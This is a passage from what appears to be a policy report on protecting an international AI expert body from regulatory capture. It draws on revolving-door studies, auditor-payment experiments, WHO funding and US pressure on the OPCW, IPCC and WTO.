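The bigger gap in the study by deHaan and colleagues is that it starts after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might do it earlier, by letting a case drop, and the SEC does not publish the investigations it abandons. The researchers tried to test for this using cases with heavy media coverage, where they assume lawyers have less freedom to drop charges, and found no difference. That did not satisfy Michael Smallberg, an investigator at POGO, who told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that his group had found contacts between current and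 former staff long before cases reached litigation. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

deHaan and colleagues also looked at loyalty to a past employer. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyer and case, those who had come from private law firms were no softer than the rest. Senior people may be different, though. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reads Cox and Thomas as warning that movement among the SEC's division heads may expose the agency to cultural bias. No rule on job offers would reach that.

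### Bank examiners on a rotation

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares how state and federal examiners rate the same US banks. State and federal agencies take turns examining many banks, every 12 or 18 months, whatever the bank's condition. Federal examiners downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, which suggests that the leniency did harm.

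One study used the online CVs of former state bank examiners to test whether hopes of a bank job explained their leniency. The share who had moved into the financial sector was lower in states with more lenient examiners, the opposite of what the revolving-door account predicts. Concern about the local economy explained the leniency much better. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap in leniency between state and federal examiners by about 50%.

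Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the evidence refutes the revolving-door account, but that conclusion is stronger than their test allows. They use the same share as a sign of how good a state's examiners are, because banks hire able people. An able examiner might catch more problems in general and still spare the one bank she hopes to join, and a state-wide average would show only the first effect. The study does establish that examiners can be lenient for reasons unrelated to their own job prospects. Members of an expert body who worried about unemployment or growth at home could be lenient with developers without expecting a favour.

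### Advisers with money at stake now

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts, who vote on questions about new drugs. Many of these experts also take money from drug companies. Pham-Kanter's study covers 1,379 committee members and, according to Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, found that members with financial ties only to the company behind the drug were more likely to vote in its favour. This could partly be because companies choose advisers who already like their products. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias, perhaps because a vote for one company's drug can hurt another company that also pays the adviser.

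That offset would work for only some of the expert body's decisions. When the body rules on a single training run, an adviser paid by three developers has reasons to vote either way. Ending the halt for everyone would benefit all three, so all her ties would give her a reason to vote for it.

Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, also studied the FDA committees, with less clear results. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely under a broader one. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their financial conflicts did.

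Conflict-of-interest rules can also overlook some seats. The FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, and Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency has paid less attention to drug-company funding of the groups these representatives come from. An AI panel with public seats would need to check who funds the groups that fill them.

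### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what future employers want. A law firm that files patents gains directly from a lenient examiner. A firm that defends companies against the SEC sells its skill in fighting the agency, so it wants to hire the SEC lawyers who were hardest to beat.

The studies also make different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann ask whether an examiner treats his future employer better than he treats others, while deHaan and colleagues ask whether lawyers who leave are tougher than lawyers who stay, which is little evidence of how they treat any one firm. Both patterns can hold at once, and they do in the patent data. Later patents cited the work of departing examiners 6% to 9% more often overall, so these examiners seem to have been better than their colleagues except where their own prospects were involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann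 cite similar research on credit-rating analysts, who gave companies that later hired them ratings about a tenth of a standard deviation higher, although one group of such analysts was more accurate overall.

How visible a decision is probably matters too. An SEC lawyer fights in open court against an opponent who may later hire him, while a patent examiner decides largely alone, under a supervisor with little time to check. Decisions on training runs could resemble either. A public ruling on a famous model that rival developers are watching would reward members for rigour. An approval in a technical annex, based on evidence that only a few members saw, would be much more like a patent grant, so the patent results are the ones to worry about there.

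### Examiners who work inside the firm

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what the bank should learn from the financial crisis. The New York Fed supervised some of the country's largest banks and kept examiners on their premises. Beim's team reported that a number of people thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference" to the banks and had been slow to find problems or follow up on them.

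Jobs and money play little part in the study's explanation. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, the study found that in-house examiners relied on good relations with bankers to do their work and often believed that avoiding confrontation would help. They needed information every day from people who could delay it. Some interviewees quoted in CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) attributed the deference to a lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence among the Fed's own managers. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." In PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim said that senior officers had asked him to remove the remark and that he had refused.

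This evidence comes from interviews and has no comparison group of examiners who worked off-site, so it cannot show how much of the deference came from working inside the bank. But the New York Fed commissioned the study and had no reason to want a finding of deference. The problem apparently persisted five years later. The opening remarks at *Senate Hearing 113-570* (2014) referred to former employees' accounts of the New York Fed's examination teams and described the situation as "back to business as usual".

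AI companies are now copying this arrangement. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories with "employee-like" access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture, and that tensions over who may publish findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. They worry that embedding will make evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal. Embedded evaluators also start from a weaker position than the Fed's examiners, who had legal authority. Because they are there at the developer's invitation, they have more reason to stay on good terms with it.

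Assessors embedded with a developer see things that never appear in written submissions, and a ban on embedding would lose that information. An expert body might instead have embedded staff gather evidence and leave the judgment to people who don't work with the developer every day.

Rotation is another remedy, but its effect depends on who takes the next turn. Before the 1990s reforms, state and federal examiners oversaw the same banks in the same period. Agarwal and colleagues found that once the two began to alternate, banks received better ratings and held slightly less capital than similar banks outside the scheme, because the stricter examiner came half as often. If the United States and China both supplied inspectors, they would do better to inspect together than to take turns.

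### What bans did to enforcement and recruitment

The best evidence on post-employment rules comes from the US federal government, where some restrictions begin only when an employee's base salary passes a threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined payroll records for 22 million federal employees and found a cluster of people paid just under the threshold. Some regulators apparently gave up higher pay to avoid the restrictions. According to their ProMarket article, *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), these employees also pursued fewer enforcement actions and reduced the cost of complying with many rules.

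The restrictions have a small effect. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* estimates that scrapping all of them would raise leniency by almost 3% and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs. These rules are mild, and a stricter ban might do more. The clustering suggests that an expert body should apply its rule to everyone who handles evidence, including junior testers, not only to members above a certain rank or salary.

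Revolving-door laws have also had limited effects in other studies. US states introduced them at different times, and the laws held down industrial electricity prices for a while but did not affect residential or commercial prices. Silano (2022), in *The effectiveness of revolving door laws*, compared the law in eight OECD countries with the careers of public debt managers and found that people moved freely between the public and private sectors despite the rules, because governments barely monitored or enforced them. Such rules would be even harder to enforce on members of an international panel. A member who goes home after her term answers to her own country's courts, and her government may welcome her joining its leading company.

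DeHaan and colleagues expect that an agency that restricts its staff's later jobs in industry must pay more or hire weaker lawyers. Tabakovic and Wollmann likewise warn that cooling-off periods can deter talented people from taking the job, and they stop short of recommending them based on their findings. These are predictions, but the effects of a different rule have been measured on FDA committees. That rule excluded people with current ties to industry and did not restrict later jobs. Cooper and Riskind found that after an act of Congress effectively barred members with conflicts of interest, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what a safety campaigner would have wanted. By 2014 Congress had relaxed the FDA's conflict rules.

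### The case for industry experience

Cooper and Riskind's result is probably the strongest argument for letting people with industry ties serve. An expert who does not know where a developer's test is likely to fail can do little but accept the developer's account of the test. Bank supervision offers similar evidence. State agencies with more experienced examiners and more spending on training behaved more like their tougher federal counterparts, and Beim's interviewees blamed inexperience for the deference they saw.

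The need for experts with industry experience is greater in AI, because much of the practical knowledge about training frontier models sits inside a few companies. A panel that barred everyone who had ever worked for a developer would rely heavily on people who had never trained the kind of system they were judging. It would also exclude former employees who left because they distrusted their company, and who know best what to ask.

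The studies support different rules for each of the three ties. Past employment looks the least dangerous, though the evidence comes from one small sample of lawyers, so former developer staff could serve if they stood aside from cases involving their old company. Money from a single developer looks worse and is easy to forbid. Future jobs are the hardest to deal with, because the expert body would need to ban later work for any developer, not just paid appearances before the body, and pay members enough to make up for it. A year's salary for each of 15 members would cost very little next to what one approval could be worth to a developer.

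### Staff movement and shares in AI

The evidence about AI itself is much thinner. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They counted 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of capture. The patterns they describe include former policymakers advising or joining major AI companies, and officials owning shares in companies they regulate. The most common patterns involved how companies frame the debate and get around existing law.

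That ranking agrees with the 2024 interviews by Wei and colleagues, in which the revolving door was not among the top six channels of influence. But news coverage of lawmaking is a poor guide to a technical panel, because reporters write about arguments more readily than about who hired whom. A count of press reports also can't show how often evaluators go on to work for developers, or whether any of them softened a finding before they moved.

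Share ownership became a more pressing issue when Anthropic went public. Technology start-ups commonly pay staff partly in shares, and people who leave often keep them. Some of the former staff who know enough to evaluate Anthropic's models may therefore have a large financial stake in the result. A former employee who still held $1 million of Anthropic shares when the company announced its training delay gained $159,000 by the end of the day. As that rise on news of a slowdown shows, it would be hard to guess which way a shareholder on the panel would lean, and it is simpler to require her to sell.

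Selling is also easier now, because listed shares can be sold on any trading day while shares in a private company can be difficult to sell. Companies usually bar insiders from selling for some months after a flotation, however, and a former employee who joined the expert body during that time would have to stand aside from Anthropic's cases and from any vote on the halt as a whole. The rule would need to exempt very small holdings, because pension and index funds will soon give them to millions of people. It would also need a public register, since outsiders could not otherwise check what members still own.

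## Can the body be independent of those who pay for it?

Selling shares would remove a member's own stake in a developer, but the expert body would still need money every year for salaries, computers for testing, and any outside evaluators. Whoever supplied that money could reward or punish the whole institution without offering anyone a job. Preventing a regulated firm from choosing or paying its evaluator seems to give real protection against the firm, but protecting a body from a large state that stops paying is much harder.

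### What each payer can hold back

How the body is paid matters as much as who pays it, because a payer has influence if it can decide how much to give, when to pay, what the money is for, or whether to pay again.

| Payer | Size | Timing | Purpose | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, by contract | Negotiated | Developer can delay job by job | Developer sets the task | Developer can hire someone else |
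| Developer, by compulsory fee | Set by rule | Late payment breaks the law | Body decides, within the fee law | Industry can bargain when the law expires |
| State, by compulsory share | Set by a formula | State can pay late | Members agree the budget jointly | Due until the state leaves |
| State, by voluntary gift | State decides | State decides | State often names the use | State can simply stop |
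| Philanthropist | Donor decides | Usually fixed for the length of the grant | Agreed in the grant | Donor can simply stop |

Payment by contract gives the payer all four levers. Developers now choose and pay for their own outside evaluations, which Kalkar and colleagues compare to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency would not give a package of mortgages the top rating, the bank went to another. Each agency knew that a strict rating would lose it the business, so nobody had to bribe one.

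Firms can be made to pay for oversight without choosing who carries it out, though. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order a firm to undergo an outside review. The firm always pays, but the authority may pick the reviewer. In the United States, listed companies must pay a fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, and they face legal action if they refuse.

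Paying in advance also helps, but only until the money runs out. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Trustees must consent before anyone can end a board member's contract. But the board has no other income, so it still depends on Meta's willingness to top up the trust.

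*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will. It counts free computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. Among twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, money or model access never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the paper judged independence from published documents. Still, an expert body short of computing power might be tempted to accept it free from a developer, who could then switch it off. The nonprofit evaluator METR relies largely on grants, which donors cannot withdraw so suddenly.

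### Polluters and their auditors in Gujarat

The best test of whether it matters who pays comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, the most polluting plants needed an outside auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme already had protections that the designers of an expert body might well copy. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

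These protections did little. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably never took all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

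1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

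Near the end, the researchers repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings put 59% of the plants above it. Auditors seem to have invented numbers that would attract no attention, because 73% of their particle readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

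The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants where the pool paid it, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

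Pollution also fell. A survey about six months after the last audits found average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group explain part of this, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was just over the limit, but in more than 70% where the reading was over ten times the limit.

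Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together and had too few plants to test each separately, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, so that part probably had its own effect, but every plant in the new system got it at once. Duflo and colleagues doubt the parts would work well alone. An auditor could take higher pay without reporting accurately if nobody checked the readings, and repeat readings would achieve little if the auditor still needed to please the plant to be hired again.

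### Would it work with a handful of developers?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough for random assignment to make a difference. If only three evaluators can test a frontier model, a developer can cultivate all three, and they may also want other work from it. Reassuringly, some Gujarat firms reported honestly for the pool while still selling audits to other plants, but an AI evaluator's other clients would be the same few developers it was judging. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore forbid evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

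Repeat measurements are also harder in AI. Two competent teams using the same equipment should get similar readings from one chimney, but they can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous because one tried harder or thought of a better test. A second team could catch a false report by rerunning the first team's tests on a stored copy of the model, but this wouldn't show that the tests were the right ones. Paying evaluators for agreement might also penalize the only team to notice a danger. Kalkar and colleagues would pay for completing agreed stages of work and rule out any bonus for finding more failures. That avoids the false alarms that a large reward for bad news could produce, but it also gives up the pay for accuracy that seems to have helped in Gujarat.

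A 20% chance of a check is too low for this purpose. Gujarat's auditors reported on several pollutants at several plants, so repeated lying would probably be caught. But a single false report would go unchecked four times out of five, and one may be enough to restart training. With only a few large decisions a year, the expert body could repeat every test that mattered. In Gujarat the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, on Duflo and colleagues' tentative estimate, produced benefits worth $7,300. Repeating AI tests would cost far more, but very little compared with what a developer stands to gain from an approval.

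Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI evaluators in general. Developers would pay into a compulsory pool, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but could not pick its own. Part of the pool would fund a reserve for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto. The administrator would choose among bids or rotate the work, which is more realistic than a lottery when so few evaluators are qualified.

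The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges doing the repeat readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors. That risk would be greater in a small field where most evaluators know one another.

### Drug fees and their deadlines

Kalkar and colleagues also cite drug fees as a model for AI, because drug companies pay for reviews but the FDA decides. The comparison omits the deadlines the FDA accepted in return when Congress let it charge these fees in 1992. According to the Harvard Gazette (2008), the agency had to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts, and a 1997 law shortened the limit to 10 months. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that no law required the agency to meet the deadline. Either way, the fees would lapse unless Congress renewed them every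 five years, which gave the FDA good reason to meet the deadlines.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees paid for more reviewers, so the faster decisions were not necessarily careless.

In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Of the drugs approved then, 14% later received the FDA's strongest warning label or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of other drugs.

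The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* also quoted an FDA official's objection that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed some too. His corrected figures, in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those are about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would change the comparison considerably. The 88 drugs are also only 28% of the total, not a vast majority, so the two sides probably defined "near the deadline" differently.

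*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and linked this pattern to later safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the study had left out obvious confounding factors and contained errors. Using corrected data, they found that the link with safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had answered the 2008 study as an economist at the FDA, the agency under criticism, but that does not make their analysis wrong. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the link between deadlines and the quality of decisions as potential.

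Both sides agree that the bunching happens but disagree about the harm. Difficult drugs take longer to review and might cause more problems later, regardless of the deadline. The same law introduced both the fees and the deadlines, so this history is weak evidence of what fees would do on their own.

A developer paying a compulsory fee would probably want a promise of a quick decision, and could press for one each time the fee came up for renewal. The body could refuse any timetable or, if it had to accept one, insist that the halt stay in place when it missed a deadline. If a missed deadline ended the halt instead, a developer could resume training by submitting more evidence than the staff had time to read.

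### Gifts with a purpose attached

States can influence a body by choosing which of its work to fund, without saying anything about its findings. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can spend its member states' compulsory dues on anything in the agreed budget, but in 2020–21 dues covered only 16% of it. The rest of its income is voluntary, and the states and foundations that provide it usually assign the money to a particular disease, programme or country. Polio eradication attracted generous donors, while work on chronic diseases, which kill far more people, had trouble finding money.

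A donor could do the same to an AI body without challenging a finding. It might pay for the team that tests whether models help people build biological weapons, but leave the team that studies loss of control with two staff. The body would then have strong evidence on one danger and almost none on the other, and a panel relying on that evidence could conclude that the second danger was small. A donor could just as easily pay to expand the office that processes exemptions.

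WHO's member states agreed in 2022 to raise their dues in steps, aiming to cover half of the 2022–23 core budget by 2030–31. They approved 20% increases for 2024–25 and again for 2026–27. Each increase needs a new vote, so the reform depends on their continued support.

The United States had been WHO's largest contributor, providing roughly 15% to 18% of its income in recent budgets. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal and paused further payments. The withdrawal did not take legal effect until 22 January 2026, but the money stopped almost at once. The United States also left about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. WHO had proposed a budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27, but in May 2025 its members approved $4.2 billion, a cut of 21%. Cuts by other donors also contributed. By late 2025 WHO expected to lose almost a quarter of its staff posts by mid-2026.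 Without the American share, the latest increase in dues was worth only about $90 million a year.

Dues did not protect WHO from its largest member, which could leave or not pay. But unlike gifts tied to a named purpose, dues let an agency decide what to cut and what to keep.

### A levy on developers or shares from states

If the expert body cost $200 million a year and its member states paid according to the United Nations' formula, the United States would owe 22% and China about 20%, or $84 million between them. If both stopped paying, every other member would have to raise its contribution by 72% to fill the gap. The WHO case shows that either country could withhold its money within days by delaying a payment, while remaining a member in good standing. A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the loss of both contributions for a little over two years.

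A levy on developers, paid into a common fund, would be harder to cut off so quickly. A developer that refused to pay would be breaking the law in its own country, and one that wanted approval for a training run would have little reason to weaken the body that had to approve it. The sums are also small for companies this large. If reports of its commitments are right, Anthropic will spend about $52 billion a year on computing, and a 0.1% levy on that would raise $52 million.

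Governments would still have some control over a levy. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so two legislatures could repeal most of it, and a president might order companies to withhold payment. But a government usually takes longer to change a law than to miss a payment, particularly if companies pay the fund directly rather than through a national treasury. With a levy, the body would depend on two governments instead of many, but it would probably have more warning before it lost funding.

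The choice of what to tax could do more damage than the choice of who pays. A levy on training compute would raise almost nothing during a halt, when the body would most need money. A fee for each approved run would be worse, since the body would earn more by approving more. A levy on the chips a developer owns or on its revenue would avoid both problems, because companies could keep running and selling existing models during a halt. It would still be safer to set the body's budget first and divide the cost among developers, so that its income would not grow with the industry.

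Who would benefit from cutting the body's funding depends on what happens to the halt if the body cannot reach a decision. If the halt continues until the body votes to end it, cutting funds would suit any party that wanted a longer halt. If the halt expires unless the body renews it, cutting funds would suit any developer that wanted to resume training soon. A halt that continues by default therefore works well with a levy on developers, since most of them would need a functioning body to approve their training runs. Compulsory state contributions and a reserve could fund the body while a government was trying to stop the levy.

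## How do governments steer expert bodies through appointments, dismissals and pressure?

A government that cannot or does not want to cut off an expert body's funding can still influence its members and staff. It can choose who joins, refuse them a second term, get them dismissed, leave their seats empty, or pressure the managers who approve their work. The United States has used most of these methods on international bodies since 2000, usually within the rules. Each method has a matching protection, but most assume that the state still wants the body to exist.

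### Why powerful states accept fair rules

The political scientist Randall Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), describes a bargain that explains why powerful states join bodies whose rules restrain them, and why weaker states join bodies that powerful states can sometimes control. In ordinary times everyone follows the formal rules, which give weaker states more say than their size would suggest. When a powerful state cares intensely about an issue, the others let it take control temporarily through unofficial channels, because they would rather have it inside the organisation than outside.

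Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, traces this to the powerful state's ability to do well on its own. Other members know that such a state cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that badly hurts it. If bending the rules is too easy, weaker states have little reason to stay. If bending them does the powerful state too much harm, usually through bad publicity, it may leave.

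Most of the evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble on condition that they change their economic policies. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) describes how the United States could control decisions with only 17% of the votes. The board almost always decided unanimously, and it could not amend a loan that management had already negotiated. Directors representing other member countries did not take part in the negotiations or see the confidential briefs. These rules mainly shut out countries with few other ways to learn about the negotiations, although they looked like protection for the staff. The US director routinely interviewed negotiators before and after their trips to Latin America, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the details of loans to Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea.

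Stone tested the theory on the 96 countries that had IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. He sorted the IMF's conditions into 19 categories and counted how many applied to a borrower at each review, which averaged about six. He used US aid to measure how much a borrower mattered to Washington. Among borrowers with capable governments and an urgent need for money, one standard deviation more US aid was associated with a third fewer categories of conditions. Among countries that got no US aid, urgency made no difference to the number of categories. Weaker governments in no great need of money faced about 20% more categories if they received more aid, though few loans fitted that description.

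This is more convincing than a simple link between aid and easy terms. A hidden difference such as wealth might explain why America's friends get softer loans, but probably not why they get them only when they are desperate. Loan documents from 1997 to 2003 also show fewer conditions for countries that voted with the United States at the UN, especially before elections. Steinwand and Stone (2007), in *The International Monetary Fund*, found substantial evidence that the IMF's major shareholder states influenced every stage of its lending.

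Scholars disagree more about how the influence works. Some think the United States gets its way at the IMF more through its formal votes than through back channels. Stone reports that Kleine, a contributor to his collection on informal governance, disputes that state power explains such governance in the European Union. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that institutional rules can help balance power between members, even though international organisations often seem to be controlled by great powers.

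If Stone is right about the IMF, outsiders watching the expert body should look hardest at the exceptions it grants. In his data, the United States left the IMF's general policy alone and intervened to help particular clients at urgent moments. A government could likewise support a strict compute threshold in public while pressing for an exemption for one developer that was short of time or money. Stone expects this kind of interference where power is concentrated and the leading state's interests change quickly, and frontier AI fits both conditions well. Rivalry between the two dominant states, the United States and China, would not prevent it if they traded exemptions, because then nobody with much influence would have a reason to object.

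### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that governments have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making more. Its first head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, took office in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the member states reappointed him by acclamation for another four years. On 28 February 2002 the US representative criticised his management and asked him to resign.

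Bustani stayed, and the United States put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council in March. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all the Council's members. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference of member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions and two states absent.

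The rule on abstentions decided both votes. An abstention had the same effect as a no vote in the Council but did not count in the Conference. The March motion would have passed under the Conference's rule, with 77% of the votes cast, and the April motion would have failed under the Council's rule, with 48 supporters out of 100. Most of the 43 governments that abstained may have wanted to avoid a quarrel, as Stone would expect of states whose interests are not at stake.

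The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy, negligence and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that Washington wanted him removed because he was trying to get Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty, which would have brought in inspectors and weakened the case for war. John Bolton, the US official who led the campaign, maintained that the problem was incompetence.

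Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from staff of many international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges found that the Conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States, for reasons they called extremely vague. They did not settle the argument over motive or rule on Bustani's claim that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he remained.

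The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political act that no court could review, and that its head was not a staff member with a right of appeal. The judges rejected both arguments and held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the reasons are political. Heads of organisations serve fixed terms partly to protect their independence, and those terms would not protect them if the governments that appoint them could dismiss them at will. The judges accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the official had defended himself before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had no such hearing.

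The tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay his salary up to May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and by then someone else had it. The ruling came almost 15 months after the vote. Because the OPCW had to pay, the United States contributed only through its share of the budget. A state that wanted to stop one decision would probably consider that a small expense.

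### Robert Watson and the ExxonMobil memo

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate science for governments, which also elect its chair. On 6 February 2001, 17 days after George W. Bush became president, ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo about the US team working with the panel. In the copy that Climate Files published as *2001 ExxonMobil's Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*, company lobbyist Randy Randol asked whether the United States could have the chair, Robert Watson, replaced. He also asked whether three Clinton-era officials had lost their positions of influence, and recommended two prominent climate sceptics for roles on the US team. A company spokesman later said that ExxonMobil had sent the memo but that none of its employees had written it.

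In April 2002 the United States declined to renominate Watson. Brown (2002) reported in The Guardian that the United States had proposed other candidates, which led to the first contested election for the post. Governments chose Rajendra Pachauri of India. According to Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, a minister said that the UK had strongly supported Watson and that Pachauri had won by a clear majority.

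The memo shows that an oil company wanted Watson out and thought Washington might be able to arrange it. Washington acted 14 months later, and the memo does not show that the request was the reason. The Bush administration had its own objections to climate policy and had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited rich countries' emissions. The New York Times reported that energy lobbyists and some Republican politicians regarded Watson as biased towards cutting the use of coal and oil.

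The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, made the memo public with *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002). Its *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* links the lobbying to Watson's removal more firmly, noting that the decision against him came immediately after private talks with oil, electricity and car lobbyists. The timing is suspicious, but NRDC was campaigning on the issue, and lobbyists often meet officials who have already made up their minds.

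The link between American opposition and Watson's defeat is even weaker. Each government had one vote, and many had their own reason to want Pachauri, who became the first chair from a developing country. By Carpenter and Moss's three tests, the company's intent is clear, its effect on the outcome is plausible but unproven, and nobody has shown that the panel's findings moved in its favour. The panel's next major report, in 2007, attributed recent warming to human emissions with more confidence than its report under Watson.

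### An appeals court with no judges

In Stone's account, the dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO) looks hard to manipulate, because its judges had to justify their rulings by legal reasoning and a government that pressured them would have looked improper. But the United States could refuse to appoint any judges, so it did not need to pressure them.

The WTO's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. Its seven members served four-year terms and could seek a second, and each appeal required three of them. WTO members filled the seats by consensus, so a single government could block an appointment. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American member. In 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea and openly objected to rulings he had helped write. His colleagues warned that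 tying reappointment to particular cases would damage trust in their independence.

From 2017 the Trump administration refused to let the WTO start filling any vacancy on its Appellate Body. By 11 December 2019 only one member remained, too few to hear a new appeal, and that member left in November 2020. The Biden administration continued to refuse. US officials complained that the body missed its 90-day deadline, created obligations that governments had never accepted, and let members finish cases after their terms had expired. Some other governments thought some of these complaints were fair but did not want to close the body.

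With no members left on the appeals court, a government that lost in the first round could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because no one could hear the appeal. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute appeals process in 2020, but it binds only the governments that joined, and the United States did not. An expert body that replaced its members by consensus would give every government on it the same power to block appointments.

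### China's place in a World Bank ranking

*Doing Business*, an annual World Bank report, ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their rank. In the draft of the edition published in October 2017, China fell from 78th to 85th. Staff then changed China's figures on three measures, and the published report ranked it 78th.

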